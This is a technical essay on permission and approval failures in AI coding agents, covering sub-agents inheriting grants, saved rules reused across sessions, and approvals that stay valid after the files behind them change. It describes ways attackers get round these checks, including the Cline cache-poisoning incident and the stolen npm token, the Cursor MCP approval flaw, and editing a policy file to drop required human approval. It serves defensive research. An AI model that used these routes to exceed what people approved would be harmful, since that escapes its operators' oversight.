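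The narrow permissions on Cline's issue-sorting job gave less protection than they seemed to. The job's token could read the repository and edit issues but could not change code. However, the job shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. GitHub stores files in this cache so that later jobs can run faster. An attacker who took control of the issue-sorting job could replace those files, and the release job would then load them and run the attacker's code.

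The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published his report on February 9. It then removed the workflows within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which people install the command-line program. The exposed token still worked, although npm's management page showed no active tokens.

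On February 17, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous release except that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The company calls the addition benign and says it found no other unauthorised release. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the package as malicious code, which is fair because it installed another program without the user's consent.

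The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the token, but not how this person got it. It credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. Removing the agent did not end the danger, because the credential it had helped to expose remained valid for another eight days.

Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agents and says any future ones will be read-only and have no shell. Workflows that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. The company has replaced its long-lived npm token with a system that links each release to a particular workflow run and version of the code. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one no longer works.

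## Does an approval carry over to a later session or another agent?

An agent can go beyond what a person approved even when no attacker is involved. For example, a developer might approve a command on Monday for the task in front of her. On Thursday, a nightly job or a sub-agent doing part of the agent's work runs the same command, and the harness applies her earlier approval. Whether that is a fault depends on whether she meant to approve the command only for Monday's task.

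Yang Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026) formalizes the problem and tests it on Claude Code. Wang assumes a well-behaved model, an ordinary task and no hostile text, so any mismatch comes from how the harness applies approvals.

### Grants, calls and how they come apart

In Wang's notation, a grant has five parts:

*G* = (principal, agent, session, tool, scope)

The principal is the person who gave the approval. The agent and session are the ones present at that moment, and the scope is the approved text or pattern, such as `npm run test *`. A later call has four parts:

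*c* = (agent, session, tool, arguments)

The arguments are the literal command. Someone who approves a pattern hasn't yet seen any particular command, so there is no single approved action to compare with the one that runs. Wang therefore defines grants and calls separately.

A grant covers a call if the tool and command fit its scope and the agent and session match those in the grant. An operator can explicitly extend a grant to other agents or sessions. Wang counts it as a failure if the harness runs a call outside the grant without asking again. For example, suppose a developer lets her agent run a script that updates a status file, and a sub-agent runs the script instead. Unless she has extended the grant to the sub-agent, it doesn't cover this call, even though the command is identical.

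An admitted call can also do more than the grant's text permits. Wang writes *E*(*c*, σ) for everything call *c* does when the machine is in state σ, which includes the machine's installed hooks and programs. Perm(*c*) is the set of effects the text permits. The failure occurs when *E*(*c*, σ) ⊈ Perm(*c*), meaning that at least one effect is not permitted.

In Wang's example, a developer approves `git commit -m "wip"` to record work in progress. Her project has a Git hook that adds every changed file before each commit, so the commit includes unfinished notes she never meant to record, even though the agent runs exactly the approved command. The harness could detect the sub-agent by comparing two recorded values, but to detect the notes it would need information about what the hook does.

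### Why a saved rule fits every session

When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that contains a tool and a pattern but no session identifier. When a later call matches the rule, the harness has the current session's identifier and passes it to hooks, but it can't compare it with the session in which the user approved the rule. Someone who finds the rule later also can't tell from it which conversation it came from, or whether a given use is the first in a new session.

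Anthropic intends this: Claude Code can limit an approval to one session, as it does for file edits.

### What sub-agents get from their parent

Claude Code gives each sub-agent its own identifier, which the harness could use to tell agents apart, and includes it in the data it passes to hooks. According to Wang, however, the code that matches calls to allow rules never checks this identifier. Anthropic documents that built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules.

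This inheritance is useful in an unattended run. If the style-fixing agent asked a sub-agent to check one folder, and the sub-agent couldn't use the rule for the style checker, the harness would deny the call and the sub-agent couldn't do the check. Kimi's *Agents and Sub-Agents*, the guide for Moonshot's coding agent, states that "always allow" rules the main agent has accepted pass to every sub-agent it starts. In Docker's agent, sub-agents inherit the session's mode.

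An approval can also pass from a sub-agent to the main conversation. If a developer gives a lasting answer to a prompt from a background sub-agent, Claude Code applies it to the whole session.

A sub-agent can even have more freedom than its parent. When the main conversation runs in `dontAsk` mode, a Claude Code sub-agent normally runs in the mode set by its own definition file, which may be part of the project. If a contributor adds a sub-agent whose file sets `acceptEdits`, and the style-fixing agent delegates to it, the sub-agent could edit `.github/workflows/release.yml`, which the job's allow list excludes. Since version 2.1.267, a sub-agent's file can't set `bypassPermissions` this way. Maintainers can avoid the problem with bare mode, which doesn't search for project sub-agents.

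OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that when Codex starts a sub-agent, it reapplies the parent agent's current sandbox and approval choices, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. A reviewer sub-agent defined as read-only may therefore start with broader access if the parent is running with `--yolo`. When an unattended sub-agent needs a new approval, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

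### Kiro's rule: the stricter policy wins

Kiro checks every call by a sub-agent against two policies, the parent session's and the sub-agent's own. Kiro's *Invoking as sub-agents* explains that a deny rule in either policy blocks the call, and an ask rule in either produces a prompt. The sub-agent's allow rules can't grant permissions that the parent session lacks.

Suppose the style-fixing agent may run only the style checker, and it starts a sub-agent whose own file allows `npm publish`. In Kiro's 2.x command-line program, the sub-agent could publish. Under the newer rule, which applies only to the V3 harness, the call needs approval, so an unattended run denies it. Kiro says marking the sub-agent as trusted doesn't change this. A local unattended run that doesn't specify a harness usually uses V2, so a script that relies on the newer rule should include `--v3`.

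Kiro's rule still permits the reuse that Wang counts as a failure. A sub-agent with no rules of its own runs under the parent session's policy, which includes approvals the user gave earlier in that session. Kiro prevents a sub-agent from exceeding its parent's permissions, but Wang counts any use of the parent's grant as a failure unless somebody has extended the grant.

The rule makes least privilege harder to enforce. If maintainers want a sub-agent to publish, they have to allow publishing in the parent's policy, so any other sub-agent that has a shell and no restrictions of its own can publish too.

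*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a finer-grained version. A parent can issue a child grant only if the child's purpose, data labels, operations and destinations are no wider than the parent's. Each grant also has a depth that must decrease at every handover, so a chain of delegations must end. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts can give a formatting agent permission to reply to the user, but not to send the text to an outside address.

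Checking such chains can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a technical report on a system called cA2A, which verified a chain in about 0.22 milliseconds per step. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds several proposals that narrow authority at each handover, but describes this as a design intuition among a few early sources, not a consensus. It gives the persuasive example of a sub-agent that only has to summarise something and so has no reason to inherit permission to write.

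### Measuring the mismatch in Claude Code

Wang ran Claude Code 2.1.197 unattended with one model, 20 times on each of seven small set-ups, and excluded two runs that ended in an error. A hook recorded each call before the harness decided whether to allow it. Wang counted a run as a mismatch if a call went through and produced an effect Wang had planted as a marker. The exception is the last row, which concerns only the description of a command.

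| Class | Set-up | Mismatches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An allowed test command also reads a file that the rule doesn't name | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Argument | An allowed commit includes extra changes because of a Git hook | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A session uses a rule that stands for an earlier approval | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A sub-agent runs a script allowed for the main agent | 18 of 19 | 95% | 75–99% |
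| Tool, different tool | The agent tries the shell when it may only fetch from one web domain | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0–17% |
| Tool, same name | An allowed command name starts a different program | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Semantic | The description of a command leaves out the name of the file it touches | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

These rates aren't estimates of how often developers would encounter the problem, because Wang built each set-up to make a mismatch possible. The 100% results are closer to tests of fixed behaviour, because the same rule matched the same kind of command each time. Further repetitions would therefore probably add little.

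The commit task gave the model more discretion. In ten of the runs without a mismatch, the model tried to commit a narrower set of changes, for example by naming the source file. Claude Code denied these commands because they didn't match the approved text. The commit that the exact rule did allow included the notes, which the narrower commands would have left out.

One of the nine mismatches added `&& git status` to the approved command. Wang infers that Claude Code's matching allows extra text after an approved command. A simpler explanation, based on Anthropic's documentation of joined commands, is that `git status` needs no rule of its own because it is read-only.

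The same documentation weakens the test of reuse across sessions. That test used `cat`, a command that displays files, which Anthropic lists as running without a prompt or a rule. The calls might therefore have gone through even if Wang had saved no approval. This isn't certain, because Anthropic's page describes versions later than the one Wang tested, but a command that definitely needs a rule would have made a better test. Wang also wrote the rule into the settings beforehand instead of approving a command in one session and using it in another.

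In the test with a substituted program, Wang made the command name `cat` start a program that also changed a file. In one run, the model declined to write anything, reasoning that using its read permission to write would be a "backdoor", but its earlier read had already changed the file. This result matters whether or not a rule has been saved.

The scope result depends heavily on how one reads the permission. Wang treats the extra file as outside the permission because the rule's text doesn't name it, although the project's test script does. Many developers who allow a test command would expect it to read project files. Unfinished notes in a commit are a more convincing example of an effect nobody approved.

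### An environment that was not clean

In all 138 runs of the main experiment, the model received plugin instructions and a summary of a previous session in addition to the task Wang had written, because each run inherited the configuration of Wang's machine. The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, and Wang acknowledges that they may not have been.

A stray summary probably matters least where the harness decided the result. If the matching code ignores a sub-agent's identity, it does so with or without the summary. The summary could matter much more for the 45% rate, since background text might affect whether the model chooses a broad or a narrow commit.

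The results also cover only one harness. Wang tried to repeat the experiment with `codex exec` in Codex 0.154.0, but a registered hook didn't run for either a shell command or a file write. Wang found no sign that this mode checks each call for approval, but couldn't rule out a configuration error. If the mode has no such check, the sandbox is the main limit on such a run, and the experiment's question about individual approvals hardly applies.

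### A token that records who, where and when

Wang's proposed remedy, Approval Token, ties each approval to a principal, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. A separate program combines these fields with a secret key to produce a short code and stores it. Before each tool call, a hook finds the approved pattern that the call fits, recomputes the code using the current agent and session, and checks for a matching stored code that hasn't expired. If a sub-agent makes the call, the code differs and the hook denies the call.

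An early version left out the agent and session, so a sub-agent's call would have produced the same code as its parent's. The token would therefore not have prevented this kind of reuse.

When somebody approves a pattern, no literal command exists yet, so the arguments field contains the pattern itself. The token therefore restricts who can use such a rule and when, but doesn't narrow the commands the rule covers.

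Wang applied the token's checks to 118 recorded runs, leaving out the substituted program. Mismatches involving sub-agents fell from 18 to 0, and those involving sessions from 20 to 0. All 20 scope mismatches remained, as did eight of the nine involving commits. The ninth was the run with `git status` added, which was blocked because the token required an exact match.

Claude Code's saved rules don't include a session identifier, so Wang had to put an invented earlier one into each token. The session test therefore establishes that the hook rejects a mismatched identifier, but it doesn't follow a real approval from one session to the next.

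Wang also tried the token in six live runs, three with sub-agents and three with a mismatched session. The token blocked the reuse every time, but none of the runs finished its task. In the sub-agent runs, the instructions forbade the main agent from running the script itself. In the session runs, the agent could have read the file with another tool that the token didn't cover, but didn't. Wang therefore didn't test whether the token can permit a legitimate handover while blocking an unwanted one, which an unattended job would need.

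The secret key didn't affect these results because nobody tried to forge a token. A plain record of the same fields would have blocked the same calls. The key would matter against an agent that tried to create its own approvals, but Wang's prototype stored it in a file that the agent's account could read. A real deployment would have to store it where the agent can't access it.

### Effects below the call

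The token can't stop the unwanted notes from entering the commit because none of its seven fields changes. In one live run, the token correctly matched the approved commit command and allowed it, and the Git hook then added the notes as before.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that delegation can't widen authority if every handover narrows the grant and a checkpoint verifies each step. This guarantee is useful for chains of sub-agents, but a Git hook isn't a delegated agent. It starts inside a call that has already passed the check, so the checkpoint would have to control the effects of commands as well as the commands themselves to stop it.

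Wang suggests examining a project's existing hooks and scripts before granting the approval, but did not build a tool to do this. A sandbox can limit where these programs write or connect, but it wouldn't distinguish changed files that belong in the commit from those that don't.

### What "always allow" means in CI

Wang calls the rule that approvals don't carry over to a later session or another agent "our own explicit research stipulation". The rule gives the experiment a fixed standard, but for saved rules it is hard to defend as a description of what the developer agreed to. If the developer chose "don't ask again" over a plain "yes", asking her again in the next session would disregard that choice.

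People distinguish between these kinds of permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a user study about sharing personal data, participants could answer "always share" or "yes, but ask me next time". *PrivacySIM* (2026), which summarises the study's 203 responses, reports that the same person would often share a type of data with one app but not another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners' decisions depend on the task, the risk and the environment. A saved tool name and pattern omit most of that context, even when the user meant "always".

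Kiro's *Permissions* explains that when a user selects "Always allow", she also chooses whether the rule applies to all workspaces, this workspace or only this session. That choice would settle most of the disagreement about sessions. But the options don't distinguish between jobs that run while she is present and jobs that run while she is away, as access lists in Multics could.

If approvals ended with the session, a new CI session would inherit none of those that people gave at their terminals. The developer's saved rule for `git push` would no longer let the style-fixing job push from her laptop. Rules in the workflow file would still work, because a rule written for every run of a job explicitly covers future sessions. Maintainers would lose little, since they could add any missing permission to that file, where reviewers can see it.

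Sub-agents would be harder to handle. A parent agent may start them during a run, so maintainers can't always list them in advance. Maintainers would need a way to extend a grant to a class of sub-agents, preferably with Kiro's condition that no sub-agent can exceed its parent's permissions.

If "always allow" is taken literally, the job on the developer's laptop is allowed to push, and Claude Code is applying her answer correctly. That argument is much weaker for the `npm publish` rule on the long-lived runner. Even if the approval is permanent, somebody gave it for a different job, and the maintainers of the style-fixing job never decided to let it publish.

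A session also doesn't reliably show whether an approval is still current. Two CI jobs that start a minute apart count as separate sessions, while one long session can continue for days. Wang includes an expiry time in the token for this reason. For scheduled work, it makes more sense to tie a permission to the named job and give it an end date, so that it covers every intended run but no other jobs on the same machine.

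## Does an approval still hold after the files behind it change?

An approval that names its job and has an end date can still come to cover something nobody approved, because people keep editing the files the job reads. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives a deployment as an example. A reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, a workflow that runs Terraform, which creates cloud resources from text files. One of those files loads a separate folder that defines access roles. The approval record holds the path of `deploy.yml` and its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's content changes.

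After the approval, somebody edits the access-role file so that the deployed service can write to a storage bucket. The checker computes the digest of `deploy.yml`, finds that it matches the record and starts the run. The run then creates a permission the reviewer never saw.

The approval was genuine, and the approved file was unchanged. Whoever edited the access-role file needed only ordinary permission to change it, and may have had a good reason. Tying the approval to one session and one agent wouldn't have helped, since both could have stayed the same.

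Saved allow rules in Claude Code and Codex are looser still, because they record no file's content at all.

### The authority set

Hossen defines a run's authority set as the project files that the run is configured to read, written *A*(*R*, *t*) for a task *t* in a repository whose files are in state *R*. The set contains the file presented for approval and every project file it leads to, such as a script it calls or a settings file that the script loads. Because the set is based on references between files, a particular run may not read all of them. The set excludes downloaded packages, the runner's own software and the state of cloud services.

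An approval binds a file if its record lets a checker detect any change to that file. Let *S* be the set of bound files. The binding is sound if *S* covers the whole authority set, *A*(*R*, *t*) ⊆ *S*, and exact if it also covers nothing else, *S* = *A*(*R*, *t*). If the binding is unsound, some changes to the authority set can go undetected. If it is sound but not exact, the approval also lapses after edits unrelated to the task.

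Terraform and some other tools load every file in a folder. For these tools, a sound binding must also cover the folder's list of files, because otherwise somebody could add a file without changing any recorded digest.

| What the approval binds | When it is sound | When it is exact | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | The run reads no other project file | The same | A change to that file |
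| The authority set, through one combined digest | The list of files is complete | The list has no extra files | A change to any listed file |
| A manifest, which is a file that lists other files and their digests | The list is complete and the checker verifies every digest in it | The list has no extra files | A change to the manifest or any listed file |
| A whole commit | Always, if the run uses that commit's files | The run reads every file in the repository | Any later commit |

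Unlike a combined digest, a manifest lets people read which files it covers. But a checker that verifies only the manifest's own digest still binds the approval to just one file, the manifest itself.

### A worked example with three files

Hossen built a small gate that checks an approval and then runs the approved command. The approved file, `deploy.yml`, runs `scripts/deploy.py`, which reads the permissions to deploy from `policy.json`. The gate computes the combined digest in four steps:

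1. Sort the paths, which gives `deploy.yml`, `policy.json`, `scripts/deploy.py`.
2. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each file's content. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 64 hexadecimal characters.
3. For each file, write a record made of the path, a zero byte as a separator, and the file's digest.
4. Join the three records with line breaks and compute the SHA-256 digest of the result.

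Sorting keeps the digest the same whatever order the files are listed in. Including the paths ensures that the digest also changes if the contents of two files are swapped.

Hossen then edited `policy.json` so that it granted `admin` as well as `read`. The table shows the first eight characters of each digest.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of `deploy.yml` | `30c709dd` | `30c709dd` |
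| Combined digest of the three files | `843072bb` | `e250cbcf` |
| Gate that checks `deploy.yml` only | Deploys `read` | Deploys `read` and `admin` |
| Gate that checks the combined digest | Deploys `read` | Refuses to run |

In step 2, only the digest of `policy.json` changes, which changes one record in step 3 and therefore the final digest in step 4. A manifest with the old digest of `policy.json` would also make the gate refuse. With a commit binding, the gate would instead run the approved commit, whose `policy.json` still grants only `read`, and ignore the later edit. If the edit had only corrected a spelling mistake in the project's README, the combined digest would have stayed the same, but a commit binding wouldn't extend to the new commit.

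Hossen repeated the attack on local copies of two public projects. In one, a policy program reads the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from a separate settings file. Changing one line of that file from 1 to 0 removed the requirement for human approval. The policy program itself didn't change, so a check on it alone passed.

### How often the files behind an approval change

Hossen studied the history of 20 public repositories to find out how common such edits are. The sample came from searches for workflows, policies and similar files that rely on other files. Hossen checked each authority set by hand. The sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

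The history covers 5,251 commits, of which 542 change a file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file itself stays the same, so a check on that file alone would have missed them. These 296 commits appear to be ordinary development work, and they occur in 15 of the 20 repositories.

The exact percentage is uncertain because commits from one project resemble each other. Resampling whole repositories gives a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and one of them, which deploys with Terraform, accounts for 130. Without that repository, the percentage falls to 43.6%. Among the 13 repositories with at least ten relevant commits, it ranges from 0% to 92%.

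Whether the approved file changes depends heavily on the type of project. Where a workflow deploys software from separate templates and settings, the approved file stayed the same in 145 of 184 relevant commits. Where a program generates the workflow files, it stayed the same in only 1 of 24, because the generator and its output usually change together.

These figures come from projects chosen because their files depend on one another, so they don't show the rate for all repositories. They also count any change to a file's bytes, including a reworded comment, so the share of changes that altered what a run could do must be lower. Even so, a check that misses half the changes in such projects gives little assurance about what will run.

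Binding an approval to the whole authority set would have required a new approval after 542 of 5,251 commits, about one in ten. Binding it to only the approved file would have required 246 new approvals. The share of commits requiring a new approval varies by task, from 20 of 1,034 for policy decisions to 131 of 277 for workflow steps defined in the project itself.

If an approval has lapsed, a call that depends on it is refused during an unattended run, and the job may fail. A nightly job that lost its permission after every tenth commit would be awkward to run. Maintainers could avoid most of these failures by renewing the approval when they review the change, for example by updating a manifest in the same pull request.

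### Can an agent name the files?

The agent has usually read the project already, so it seems the natural choice to write the list. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each harness worked on copies of four projects. The prompt named a file under review and explained how to compute a combined digest if the run depended on several files, but the agent had to choose which files to include.

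Each harness handled each project eight times. Hossen excluded two runs in which the agent had found an earlier list of the relevant files, leaving 62 records. Each record contained a digest but no list of files, so Hossen worked out which files it covered by computing digests for likely sets of files until one matched.

In 61 of the 62 records, the agents computed the digest as instructed. Fifty-nine records covered every audited file, but only 24 covered exactly those files. Most of the extra files came from including whole folders. In one project, the deployment tool, Helm, loads the whole folder. Counting that folder as correct raises the number of exact records from 24 to 40.

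In 16 runs on the Terraform project with the same files and prompt, the agents listed five different sets of files. Codex correctly listed the same 43 files every time. Claude Code listed four different sets in eight runs. In two of those runs it included none of the 42 Terraform files, although it wrote in its summaries that the workflow used Terraform. A checker using the record from either of those two runs would accept any change to the cloud permissions.

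That project was somewhat harder than a real one because the copy lacked the file that connects the workflow to the Terraform folder. Newer models might also do better. But neither a correct digest nor a stated list would show whether the agent had left a file out. An agent that had followed a hostile instruction could omit the file the attacker planned to change.

Hossen also let the agents report that a one-file record was insufficient. They did so in 44 of 48 runs where the task used several files and in 15 of 16 runs where it used only one. A checker therefore can't use the warning to identify which tasks need a longer list.

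### Where the list should come from

Hossen recommends that the checker compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify. One such source is the tool that will do the work. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that contains the configuration it was computed from, and applying the saved plan carries out only the planned operations. The list then comes from what Terraform loaded rather than from an agent's guess.

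Where the tool keeps no such record, the project can declare the files in a manifest, which reviewers approve like any other file. Reviewers may still miss a file, but they can see and correct the list, and it stays the same from run to run. Getting the list right takes work. In Hossen's audit of 30 candidate sets, 8 were right at first, 12 needed changes, and Hossen dropped the other 10, seven of them because the set could not be completed.

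A simpler rule ties an approval to whole folders, but then unrelated edits in those folders require new approvals. The rule can also miss relevant files. In the agent test, two of the three multi-file projects each had one relevant file outside the main folders. The agent's list is still useful as a proposal that the checker compares with one of these sources.

The run must also use the same copy of the files that the checker verified. If it fetches them again after the check, somebody could have changed them in between.

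### Tool servers and hooks approved once

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a version of this fault in 2025. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that when a user approved a project's MCP server, Cursor tied the approval to the server's name rather than to any file. Anyone who could change the shared project could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless entry, then replace the command under the same name. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt each time the colleague opened the project.

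Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. In their tests of that version, any change to the server's configuration, even an added space, required a new approval. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to change the project's branch or the victim's files. An assessment in the record found no exploitation as of August 4, 2025.

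The repair ties approval to the configuration entry, but an entry often starts a script, and editing the script leaves the entry unchanged. Codex has the same limit. It skips a changed hook until the user has reviewed it, but OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that it detects changes using a digest of the hook's definition. Datadog Security Labs points out that this digest doesn't cover the scripts the definition refers to. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* describes a similar fingerprint of a hook's name and command.

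Skipping a changed hook can also remove a protection. If a colleague improves a hook that blocks edits to the release workflow, and the nightly Codex job starts before anyone reviews the new definition, the job runs without the hook. OpenAI offers a flag, `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, for automation that checks its hooks by other means.

OpenClaw, the open-source agent, had a flaw that let someone change a script after it was approved but before it ran. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, links the fix to version 2026.3.11. According to Hossen, OpenClaw now refuses commands that start an interpreter, a program that runs scripts, unless the approval is tied to exactly one local script. This works for a script that reads no other project file, but if the script loads a policy file, as in the three-file example, someone can still change the policy after approval.

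### When an approved tool gains new powers

An MCP tool can change without any edit to the project when its server is updated. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, whose command-running tool gained an input for choosing the shell. Every earlier call still worked, so the update counted as compatible, but a policy written for commands in one shell no longer determined what could run.

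In a survey of eight products, including software kits for building MCP clients, none of the six whose behaviour could be determined requires a user to approve a tool again when its inputs widen. The finding for Claude Code, one of the six, is based on its documentation, which describes permission rules that match a tool's name. The behaviour of the other two, Cursor 3.22 and Claude Desktop, could not be determined.

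Requiring approval for every change would be safer but tiresome. Ameur and colleagues counted how many new approval requests different rules would produce for already approved tools across 604 releases of 39 MCP servers over 21 months.

| When the client asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to its inputs | 1,197 |
| Only if the new inputs might allow something the old ones did not | 645 |
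| Only if some earlier call would stop working | 617 |

The last rule produces almost as many requests as the one above it but accepts 412 changes that widen a tool's inputs in some way. The researchers confirmed that at least 76 of these added or widened an input that controls something consequential, such as where to send data, and that these 76 came from a small number of servers. The rule that produces 645 requests seems to offer the best tradeoff, though it ignores changes to a tool's description, where an attacker could place instructions for the model. Nobody has tested how many of the 645 requests a user would read before agreeing.

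None of these rules can detect a service whose behavior changes while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly tested tools on 16 servers and found seven whose responses drifted while every recorded server version stayed the same. One of them reports current conditions, which are supposed to change, so drift alone isn't evidence of tampering. But the drift does show that a recorded version number is a poor guide to what a remote tool will return.

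### Skills and the things they depend on

A skill's saved instructions can rely on other skills, packages and online services as well as the files in its own folder. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who authorises a skill to make one payment to a supplier. The skill calls a helper that updates itself, and the new version changes the recipient. The skill's own folder and signature do not change.

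ClosureBound gathers everything a skill depends on, including how the parts connect, and computes a single digest of it all. The user's grant is tied to that digest and limits what the skill may do. ClosureBound checks both the digest and the limit when it prepares an action and again immediately before the action takes effect. If a dependency has changed, it refuses the action or requires a new grant. It also applies the same limit whether the agent makes a payment through a dedicated tool or a web browser, provided someone has set it up to recognise both routes.

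Zhu and Wang tested this on 40 invented cases, 32 of them unsafe. Checking only the main skill allowed 26 of the unsafe cases, and checking all dependencies only at loading time allowed 20. The full system allowed none and gave the right answer in the eight harmless cases. They wrote the cases alongside the program, so the result confirms that the design works as intended but doesn't show how well it would perform on real skills.

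The guarantee also assumes that the system finds every dependency, which may be the hardest part. Of 526 public skills that came with extra files, only 21 named every file by its full path in the main instructions, and 67 contained links to files outside their own folder. These counts suggest that a checker can't list every dependency by reading the main instructions alone. They don't measure missing dependencies, because a skill can use a file without giving its full path there.

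### Pinning a job to a commit

A CI job can often avoid having to name files. If a maintainer approves one run of one commit, and the job checks out exactly that commit, it starts with the same project files the maintainer could have reviewed. Hossen recommends this wherever a run can be pinned to a commit.

The job must identify the commit by its hash. A branch name can point to newer code by the time the job starts, so the job could run a commit that a contributor added after the maintainer approved the run. For this reason, GitHub advises using the hash after a deployment approval.

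Pinning the project's commit doesn't pin the actions that the workflow takes from other repositories. GitHub (2025) added a policy that lets administrators require those actions to be pinned to a commit hash too. GitHub (2026) announced a lock file that records a workflow's actions, including the ones that other actions use. If an action's digest doesn't match the one in the lock file, the run stops before any job starts. The format was in public preview by October 2026.

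For the style-fixing job, a pinned commit determines which files the runner starts with, but the agent then starts editing. If the agent could change the file that defines "lint", its next call to the style checker might run something the maintainer never reviewed. The job's second rule helps prevent this because it allows edits only in `src`, and "lint" is defined in `package.json`, outside that folder.

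A standing allow rule can't be tied to a commit in this way, because it is meant to keep working as the project changes and would lapse at the next commit. Tying it to an authority set lets it survive most commits, but for a style checker that set has to be defined carefully. Under a literal definition, the set includes the source files the checker reads, so the agent's first fix to one of them would end the approval.

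The maintainers could instead bind the approval to the files that determine which program runs, such as `package.json` and the checker's settings, and leave out the source code. A step before the agent starts would compute the digest of these files and compare it with the approved one, which has to be stored where a pull request can't change it. If a contributor had edited one of these files, the job would stop until a maintainer reviewed the change.

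## How can inherited grants be listed and audited?

The step that compares digests before the style-fixing agent starts can also compare permissions. It needs a list of the permissions the workflow file declares, *D*, and a list of those that will be in force on the machine, *E*. Any permission in *E* but not in *D* is undeclared, and the step should stop the job if it finds one.

On the long-lived runner, *D* contains two rules, one for the style checker and one for edits in `src`. *E* also contains the inherited rules for `npm test` and `npm publish`. The step would print the two inherited rules and fail the job before the agent started.

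Permissions that are declared but not in effect are worth printing too. Otherwise, if a deny rule on the machine blocks the declared style checker, the agent could spend several minutes achieving nothing. Both lists should also cover deny rules, the permission mode, hooks and MCP servers, since these affect what a run is allowed to do.

Comparing rules as text is crude but errs on the safe side. For example, the saved rule `Bash(npm run *)` doesn't appear in the declaration, so the job stops. It should, because the rule lets the agent run every script in the project.

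### Getting the list of effective permissions

The first event in Claude Code's JSON stream supplies part of *E*. HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.SystemMessage*, which documents a third-party library that reads this event, lists fields for the permission mode, the source of the API key, and the available sub-agents and skills, as well as tools, servers and plugins. A script could use these fields to detect a permission mode inherited from a settings file, or a sub-agent that a contributor added. Neither this documentation nor Anthropic's guide mentions allow rules or folder trust.

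Anthropic suggests using the event to fail a CI job when a plugin or MCP server didn't load. A script can use the same fields to catch a server that should not have loaded, but by then the run has begun and the server may already be running. If the script stops Claude Code with a termination signal, Claude Code starts no new tool calls but still runs any session-end hooks, including undeclared ones.

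To list the allow rules, maintainers have to read the settings, which Anthropic says can come from four files and from the organisation. The files are plain text, so a script can collect the rules before launch. But the script also has to reproduce Claude Code's logic, such as ignoring committed allow rules in an untrusted folder, and an update could change that logic. Excluding most of the sources is more reliable because it leaves little to list.

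Organisations can do this with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which would disable the saved rules for `git push` and `npm publish`. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then also ignores rules passed with the `--allowedTools` flag. If the workflow passes the style-fixing job's two rules that way, an administrator would have to put them in the managed settings, along with any deny rules the job relies on.

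This is awkward on a shared runner because a managed settings file applies to every job on the machine. If the file allows `npm publish` for the release job, the style-fixing job gets that permission too. Jobs with different needs would require separate runners or images. The setting also covers only permission rules; a separate setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, controls which hooks run.

Claude Code handles errors in managed settings more safely than errors in ordinary ones. It refuses to start if the managed file isn't valid JSON, and if it can't read a managed deny list, it also withholds the managed allow rules. A dangerous exception occurs when the operating system denies access to the file and no other managed source supplies a policy. The run then starts without a policy and only prints a message in its error output. Giving the agent's account too much access is just as serious a mistake,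 because a user with administrator rights can edit the file. The account should be able to read the file but not change it.

According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, Claude Code can fetch an organisation's settings when it signs in with an API key or a login token, as CI jobs do, so a fresh container doesn't need a copy of the settings file.

To confirm which policy applies on one machine, an administrator can run `/status` in Claude Code, which shows the managed source it selected, and `claude doctor`, which lists invalid entries. To check many machines, the administrator can use an event, documented by Anthropic, that can include a digest of the managed settings in force. Machines with the same digest have the same managed policy. If `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` is also on, the digest covers all the permission rules from settings files, so checking it against an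 approved value covers most of the comparison between *D* and *E*.

OpenAI says administrators can enforce requirements for Codex on business accounts. These requirements restrict which approval policies and sandbox modes a user may choose, and can include command rules that have a written justification. The justification helps an auditor understand why a rule exists, which is harder with a saved rule in Claude Code because it contains only a tool and a pattern.

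### Finding the rule behind an allowed call

Claude Code can export an event for every permission decision through OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting logs and measurements. Each event includes the tool, the decision and a `source`, but not the rule that matched.

The most common source in a CI job is probably `config`. According to Anthropic, this value can mean project settings, personal rules, organisation policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, or a tool safe enough to need no rule. The event doesn't show which of these applied, so the declared call to the style checker looks the same in the runner's log as the inherited call to `npm test`.

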